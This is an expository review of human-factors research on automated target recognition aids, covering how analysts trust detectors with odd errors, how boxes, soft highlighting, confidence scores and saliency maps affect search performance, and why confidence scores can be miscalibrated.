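Lower trust may help by making people search the unmarked area again, which raises u, the share of unmarked targets they find, in the formula for the team hit rate. But it may also make them reject correct cues, which lowers a, the share of correct cues they confirm. If an aid marks 80% of the targets, there are four marked targets for every unmarked one, so u must rise by four percentage points to offset each one-point fall in a. For example, if odd errors raise u from 30% to 60% and lower a from 95% to 85%, the team hit rate falls from 82% to 80%, even though the person finds twice as many of the aid's misses.

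Users can catch odd errors more often than humanlike ones and still lose too much trust in the detector. This may have happened to the mountain rescuers who searched drone photographs, who dismissed at least a fifth of the people the network had correctly marked. However, nobody measured their trust, and the number of false boxes could explain the dismissals as well as the boxes' oddness could.

Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling people specifically what the aid can't do, so that they could judge when to rely on it. This helps when someone can describe the aid's limits, such as failing in the dark, but not when errors are opaque, because nobody knows what to warn about. At most, a trainer could tell analysts that failures on easy images don't predict how well the detector performs on hard ones, if tests have shown this.

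### Who would recognise an odd error

An error looks odd only to someone who finds the image easy to read, and most people don't find radar imagery easy. *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, by Matzen, Haass and colleagues, compared eight professional SAR analysts, eight people who worked with SAR images but weren't analysts (mostly radar engineers), and eight novices. Participants searched 20 scenes without a target recognition aid. Half the scenes contained a target of the kind the analysts looked for at work. Beside each radar image was a second one that showed what had changed since an earlier pass.

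| | Analysts | Engineers and similar staff | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74.4% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Average time per scene | 9.5 s | 14.5 s | 22.4 s |
| Time until first looking at the target area | 2.1 s | 3.0 s | 5.3 s |
| Share of fixations in the target area | 38.9% | 25.3% | 17.4% |

Guessing would have given 50%, so novices could barely do the task. They would have little reason to find it strange if a detector put a box on the wrong bright patch, or if it missed a target that an analyst would find obvious. They might therefore keep trusting a detector that an analyst had given up on. This is one reason to be careful with trust studies that use students and unfamiliar imagery.

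The analysts and engineers did not differ significantly in accuracy, although with eight people in each group the study could have missed a real difference. The analysts were clearly faster and spent more of their time looking at the target area. In practice, their speed would give them more time to check the places a detector had not marked.

Engineers might be better at explaining what caused an error. A radar designer knows how a metal fence or a moving vehicle can produce a misleading bright streak, and may see why software marked it. Analysts know better what the targets look like. Neither group can tell from this knowledge which shortcuts a network learned from its training pictures, so both could recognise a false cue at once and still be unable to predict when the next one will occur. This is an inference from their skills, since the study did not test anyone's reaction to an aid.

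Expertise could make some of a detector's odd misses harder to catch. Analysts find targets quickly partly because they know where to look, and Eckstein's observers missed objects that did not fit their expectations. If a detector fails to mark a launcher in an unlikely place, an experienced analyst may also miss it, in their case because they did not expect one there.

Matzen and colleagues also gave their participants a letter-search task similar to the one later used to test simulated boxes. The analysts were faster than the novices but no more accurate (83.0% correct versus 83.3%). Letter search therefore can't show how much an analyst's knowledge of imagery would help in correcting a detector's errors.

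### Attention and prediction in the older findings

Some of the older findings depend on where a mark is, regardless of how the software chose to put it there. A box draws the eye away from the rest of the picture. Each false cue takes time to check, and people miss targets more often when they are rare. These effects should also occur with a trained detector. A box drawn by a real neural network seemed to make mountain rescuers overlook a second, unmarked person in the same photograph.

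The size of these effects may depend on whether people notice the detector's errors. Yeh and Wickens found less tunnelling with less reliable cues, presumably because people had learned to look elsewhere. If a detector's odd errors reduce trust in the same way, people may focus less on its boxes. But if they don't notice the errors, they will have no warning that they should search more widely.

The older results on false cues that resemble targets should carry over too, because they depend on whether a person can tell the cued object from a target. A distant house marked with a tank symbol is hard to rule out, whatever software put the symbol there. Trained detectors will also put false cues on things that look nothing like a target to a person, and the older experiments had few of those.

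Findings that depend on predicting when the aid will fail are less certain. In many experiments, the aid had a fixed reliability, such as 70% or 90%, and its errors were spread evenly over the images, so participants could learn roughly how far to trust it. A detector that is right 90% of the time on average may be right 98% of the time over desert and 50% over snow. An analyst who has learned the average will trust it too little over desert and too much over snow. The old rule that an aid should cue at least 70% of the targets doesn't account for this variation either.

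People tend to rely on an aid more when the image is hard. This makes sense if the aid performs better than the person at long distances, in darkness or on radar images. Someone who works with one sensor and one kind of target can learn whether it does. But whether a trained detector performs better than the person may change with the background, even though the image may look no different to the person.

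People seem to have little basis for predicting such failures. Müller cites research in which people often could predict how an AI would misclassify an image, apparently by using their own perception as a guide. This should work only for errors that people and networks share. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), people had to guess whether a system would answer questions about pictures correctly. They often expected it to succeed at questions with numerical answers, such as counting questions, although progress on those had stalled. Miscounting was still one of the most common errors that Kelly and colleagues found nine years later.

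People also don't necessarily try to work out an aid's weaknesses. When Müller's participants explained their ratings, they seldom compared the AI's performance across cases or reasoned about what it could and couldn't detect; each kind of remark appeared in fewer than 2% of the explanations. They may have seen no need to, since their task was to rate each sequence. Analysts who depend on a detector every day would have more reason to look for patterns.

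An experiment could separate the effect of marks drawing people's attention from the effect of people learning to predict the detector's errors. One group would see a real detector's marks, and another would see the same number of correct and false marks with the errors placed at random. A third group, without marks, would show how hard each target was to find. If prediction matters, the first two groups' results should diverge over several sessions as people learn any pattern in the detector's errors. If the gap between them stays at the size expected from the third group's results, people are probably responding to the marks alone.

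## Boxes, graded highlights, confidence scores and explanations

If people can't predict when a detector will fail, a better display might warn them. A detector scores every place it examines, but boxes show only which scores passed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a place that scored 0.49 gets no box, just like empty ground, and places that scored 0.51 and 0.99 get identical boxes. Designers have tried to restore some of the lost information by shading the image, showing the score, or showing which pixels influenced the network. The idea is older than neural detectors. Entin and colleagues' aid could list its three closest matches, and Zelnio and Fendley compared four forms of advice.

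An aid can give a false cue or miss a target, and analysts need a different warning for each error. A warning about a false cue has to give them a reason to doubt a box on the screen, while a warning about a missed target has to give them a reason to look where there is no box.

### Misplaced, false and missing boxes

*Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (De Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert, 2024) measured the effects of different faults in the boxes. Paid online workers counted the sea creatures in 30 aquarium photographs, with a separate group of about 36 for each type of display. The aid was simulated, so the researchers could introduce one fault at a time.

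For one group, the researchers doubled the number of boxes by adding new ones at random places, so that only half of the boxes were correct (a precision of 0.5). For another group, they removed half of the correct boxes, which gave the aid a hit rate, or recall, of 0.5. They also shifted boxes until the overlap with the correct box was half of the total area the two boxes covered. Two more groups saw small red dots instead of boxes.

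| Display | Average counting error | Seconds per image | Trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 3.7 | 18.6 | – |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 63.7 |
| Shifted boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| False boxes added | 2.5 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 23.9 |
| Correct dots | 0.7 | 15.8 | 57.7 |
| Shifted dots | 1.5 | 18.5 | 63.7 |

Counts were less accurate with false or missing boxes than with correct ones, but only false boxes significantly slowed people down. De Witte and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that each false box is one more thing to inspect and reject, while a missing box leaves one fewer thing to inspect and nothing on the screen to prompt a further search. A supervisor might therefore notice from analysts' working speed that a detector was producing too many false boxes, but their speed wouldn't show that it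 had begun to miss targets.

Workers with faulty boxes still counted more accurately than those with no marks. But the false boxes were in random places, so they were probably easy to dismiss. The counting error can also hide mistakes, because someone who counts one empty box and overlooks one fish gets the right total. It doesn't measure how many of the unboxed creatures people found.

Shifted boxes slowed people down the most but did not reduce accuracy, presumably because people had to work out which creature each box belonged to. Correct dots halved the counting error compared with correct boxes. De Witte and colleagues point out that overlapping boxes form extra rectangles, which people may count by mistake. Dots might therefore suit a row of parked vehicles, but they can cover a small target. The dots tested were nine pixels wide, and the missile launcher in the 1997 radar images was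 about ten pixels long.

### Shading the image by score

Kneusel and Mozer's alternative to boxes, soft highlighting, shades the whole image according to the score, without a threshold. In their version for satellite pictures, a neural network scores every 100-by-100-pixel square from 0 to 1 and assigns the score to the pixel at its centre. The software then blurs this map to spread each score over an area about the size of a target. It tints the grey picture red, more strongly where the blurred score is higher, but leaves the brightness unchanged so that details remain visible. A place that scored 0.3, for example, gets a faint tint.

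The first shading experiment used arrays of handwritten digits, in which online workers searched for the digit 2. A simulated classifier made likely targets darker. Without shading, each extra digit in the array added about 30 milliseconds to the search. With shading from a weak classifier (a d′ of about 1), each extra digit added 21 milliseconds, though this gain could have been due to chance. With a better classifier (a d′ of about 2.6), it added 16 milliseconds.

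In another of these experiments, Kneusel and Mozer shaded arrays according to the scores of weak classifiers. Every worker saw some arrays with a full range of shades and others with only two, split at a score of 0.5. Workers found targets faster with the full range, and the effect was small to medium. When an array could contain zero, one or two targets, people missed fewer targets with better classifiers, and the shading did not make them give up sooner on empty arrays.

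The last three experiments used satellite images and a real network that Kneusel and Mozer had trained to find McDonald's restaurants. For comparison, they drew red boxes wherever the blurred score peaked above 0.5. When every picture contained a restaurant, workers typically found it in 5.4 seconds with shading and 9.7 seconds without an aid. Workers who compared shading with boxes took 5.2 seconds with shading and 7.4 seconds with boxes.

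In the other two experiments, a third of the pictures had no restaurant. Ninety workers took part in each experiment. In one, a buzzer sounded after a wrong click and the search continued. In the other, workers submitted a single answer per picture, which is closer to an analyst's task.

| | No aid | Boxes | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with buzzer | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Restaurants found, single answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
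| Sensitivity (d′), single answer | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

The network alone had a d′ of 1.97 to 2.19, depending on the threshold, so people and the network did better together than either did alone. Part of the reason may be that they made few of the same errors. The time unaided workers took to find a restaurant was almost unrelated to the network's score for it (a correlation of −0.09), which suggests that people and the network had difficulty with different pictures.

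In the experiment with the buzzer, about a quarter of the restaurants scored below 0.5, so boxes left them unmarked. Workers found more of these restaurants with shading than with boxes or no aid, probably because many still had a visible tint. A restaurant that scored close to zero would have had no tint, and the coloured areas might have drawn attention away from it, as boxes can.

Shading's advantage over boxes is less certain than its advantage over no aid. When Kneusel and Mozer calculated d′ separately for each worker in the single-answer experiment, the difference between shading and boxes just missed statistical significance. The boxes were also a weak baseline. Pictures had six boxes on average and never more than one restaurant, so at least five in six boxes were false. A higher threshold would have removed some of the false boxes, but the researchers tested only one threshold.

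The paper is also inconsistent about false reports. According to the text, they were more common with either boxes or shading than with no aid. But the d′ values in the table are possible only if false reports fell from about 22% of empty pictures with no aid to 11% with boxes and 9% with shading.

Shading slowed workers down when there was nothing to find. In the experiment with the buzzer, they spent 11.3 seconds on an empty picture with shading, 9.6 with boxes and 9.4 with no aid. The extra time, about 18% more than with boxes, would add up for an analyst whose pictures are nearly all empty.

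In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) tested a soft highlight on moving figures. Forty soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. When a figure in camouflage walked towards them among civilians, they used the camouflage pattern to decide whether to shoot the figure or let it pass. They also reported people who appeared in nearby windows. They did the task with yellow boxes, with a soft yellow glow, and with no marks. In the two aided versions, three or four of the civilians in view usually had false marks.

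Neither kind of mark clearly changed how often soldiers confused friend and enemy, or how soon they first looked at the approaching figure. The second measure had little room to improve because the figure always appeared in one of four places. Soldiers rated their frustration at 45 with the glow and 36 without marks, and several said the glow made their eyes uncomfortable. Gardony and colleagues suspect the glow's grainy texture flickered as the figure moved.

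This result doesn't contradict Kneusel and Mozer's, because the glow didn't indicate the software's confidence. It shows that a soft mark can be unpleasant on a moving target even if a similar one works on still pictures.

### Showing how sure the software is

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) used a later version of the checkpoint task that added the software's estimate of whether the figure was an enemy. Above the box, soldiers saw either a bar filled in proportion to the estimate or a row of ten dots, some of them filled. The researchers included dots because people tend to understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage. The display changed ten times a second to show the uncertainty, and the simulated estimate became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached.

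In results from 29 soldiers, neither the bar nor the dots measurably changed the overall error rate. But the soldiers' caution seemed to change when the camouflage pattern was clear and the figure started far away. With only a box, about 18% of "enemy" answers and about 38% of "friendly" answers were wrong. With the bar, both figures were 39%, and with the dots they were 33% and 37%.

Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the software more when the figure was hard to see. If so, the display may have made them more willing to shoot at their own side. The evidence is thin, because the paper compares "enemy" with "friendly" answers for each display but doesn't report testing whether 18% differs from 33% or 39%. Soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, when the figure was still distant and the estimate was near its least accurate. Showing the estimate only after it had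 settled might have misled them less.

A coarser way to show confidence is to flag doubtful answers. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, had 130 online workers check the labels a classifier supposedly gave to animal pictures. Each of the five rounds had 15 pictures and lasted 18 seconds. The workers knew the classifier had been trained only on cats and dogs. It labelled five pictures wrongly in every round. These had a yellow border, which meant low confidence, while a green border meant high confidence.

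One group saw wrong labels only on cats and dogs, and the other only on animals the classifier had not been trained on, such as squirrels. The second group rated their understanding of how the classifier worked higher, at 3.18 out of 5 compared with 2.85. They were also slightly quicker to correct an error (9.1 seconds compared with 9.6) but corrected fewer errors per round (4.25 compared with 4.57). The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the classifier performed or how willing they were to rely on it.

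Harris and colleagues suggest that people became complacent because the flags on unfamiliar animals made such good sense. They also say that the difference in corrections was small and could be spurious. Both groups had flags, so the experiment doesn't show whether flags are better than no flags.

The flags were also far more dependable than any real detector's scores. Every wrong label was flagged, so a worker could have fixed every error by checking only the pictures with yellow borders. Some workers noticed this but checked the green pictures anyway. One wrote that seeing the pattern "still didn't fill me with confidence".

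An aid can also show its score only when someone asks for it. Kneusel and Mozer cite research on mammography software that lets readers request a suspicion score for a chosen location. Readers distinguished cancers from harmless tissue better with this software than with ordinary marks. When marks appear may also matter. In a 2004 experiment that Kneusel and Mozer describe, Zheng and colleagues found that marks shown from the start could make radiologists miss more unmarked growths, while marks shown after a first reading had little effect. This is some evidence that judging first protects people from an aid's omissions, though it also suggests that they gain little from the aid.

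### Why a high score can be wrong

Harris and colleagues cite earlier work in which people performed better and decided faster with a classifier whose confidence scores reflected its real accuracy than with one that gave everything a high score. Ordinary classifiers tend to give high scores even to unfamiliar kinds of object, because they treat every object as belonging to a class they have learned.

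A classifier trained on only tanks and trucks shows how this happens. The network gives each class a raw score, t for tank and r for truck, and a standard formula turns these into a probability:

p(tank) = eᵗ / (eᵗ + eʳ)

For a clear picture of a tank, the raw scores might be 5 for "tank" and 1 for "truck", which gives a 98% probability of "tank". A missile launcher that resembles neither vehicle might score −2 and −6, which also gives 98% because the probability depends only on the difference between the raw scores. The analyst would see "tank" at 98% even though the launcher fits that label badly, because it fits "truck" even worse.

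Many detectors can reject an object as background or score each class separately, so they don't have to assign every object to one of their classes. But they learned what counts as background from the training pictures, so they may still give a high score to a kind of object or terrain that those pictures left out.

Scores are calibrated when they match how often the detector is right, so that 90% of the detections scored 0.9 are real targets. Like a detector's overall accuracy, calibration is an average, so it can hide a failure over one kind of ground. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.9, with 900 of them over desert and 100 over snow. If 873 of the desert detections and 27 of the snow detections are correct, the scores look perfectly calibrated because 90% of all the detections are correct, even though only 27% of those over snow are.

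Scores can also mislead on familiar ground when targets become rarer. Even if the targets and lookalikes look the same as they did in testing, the odds that a detection is real change with their proportions:

real odds = odds implied by the score × (targets per lookalike in the field ÷ targets per lookalike in testing)

A confidence score of 0.9 implies odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a target. If the test pictures had equal numbers of targets and lookalikes, but the field has one target for every 100 lookalikes, the odds in the field are 9 to 100, or a probability of about 8%. An analyst who reads the score as a 90% chance will accept far too many false cues.

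An agency can correct for this if it knows roughly how rare targets are, and it can check calibration separately for each sensor, season and type of ground. For unfamiliar objects, Harris and colleagues describe classifiers built to give low scores to anything unlike their training data, so that a person can take over. These methods improve the scores on boxes, but if a display shows scores only beside boxes, even well-calibrated scores give no warning of an unmarked target.

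### Showing what influenced the network

A saliency map, or heat map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. It might reveal a shortcut like the one described earlier, if the strongest colour fell on the mud around a tank instead of the tank. But the map shows only where the evidence was. An analyst who sees colour on a vehicle's roof still doesn't know which features of the roof influenced the answer or whether the answer is correct.

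In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 in which some people worked without a map for comparison, 26 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect; some reported more than one outcome. When the task was to judge the image, as an analyst does, the maps usually helped only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the maps helped mainly in tasks that involved judging the AI itself, such as predicting its answer. Saliency maps may therefore be more useful to the engineers who test a detector than to the analysts who use it.

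Most of the studies that Müller reviewed tested classifiers that label a whole picture, but *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a working detector. First, 68 young adults recruited at a university predicted which vehicles the detector would find in street scenes and where it would raise false alarms. They then studied pictures showing its correct detections, misses and false alarms, and half of them also saw saliency maps. Afterwards, everyone made predictions for new pictures.

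Participants got better at predicting false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the detector's output, but the maps did not add to either improvement. Qi and colleagues think people were already looking at the features that mattered to the detector, so they learned little from the maps.

Participants did not get better at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss, with or without the maps, even though the training pictures marked misses in blue. Current maps usually start from a detection and show what supported it, so they highlight nothing on a missed vehicle. An agency could easily show analysts a detector's past errors, and this result suggests that such examples may help them anticipate false cues more than they help them anticipate missed targets.

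The test closest to overhead imagery comes from naval mine hunting. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, Richard, Habonneau and colleagues (2024) had operators classify objects in synthetic aperture sonar images, which combine sound echoes much as SAR combines radar echoes. The help operators received ranged from none to a neural network's answer with a heat map. The heat maps slowed their responses and did not improve their classifications. Half of the operators still saw some use in the maps, so asking analysts whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it works.

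Few such tests seem to exist for aerial, infrared or radar images. Leluschko and Tholen (2023), in *Goals and Stakeholder Involvement in XAI for Remote Sensing*, examined 25 papers that applied explanation methods to aerial and satellite images. None involved users from outside the research team. Eleven of the papers aimed to make models more trustworthy, but none checked whether the explanations increased anyone's trust. A PhD project on military object detection, *From transparency to trust*, includes a planned experiment on whether explanations support well-founded trust or cause overreliance when the detector's reliability changes. The project is also developing explanations for detectors that combine infrared and colour images.
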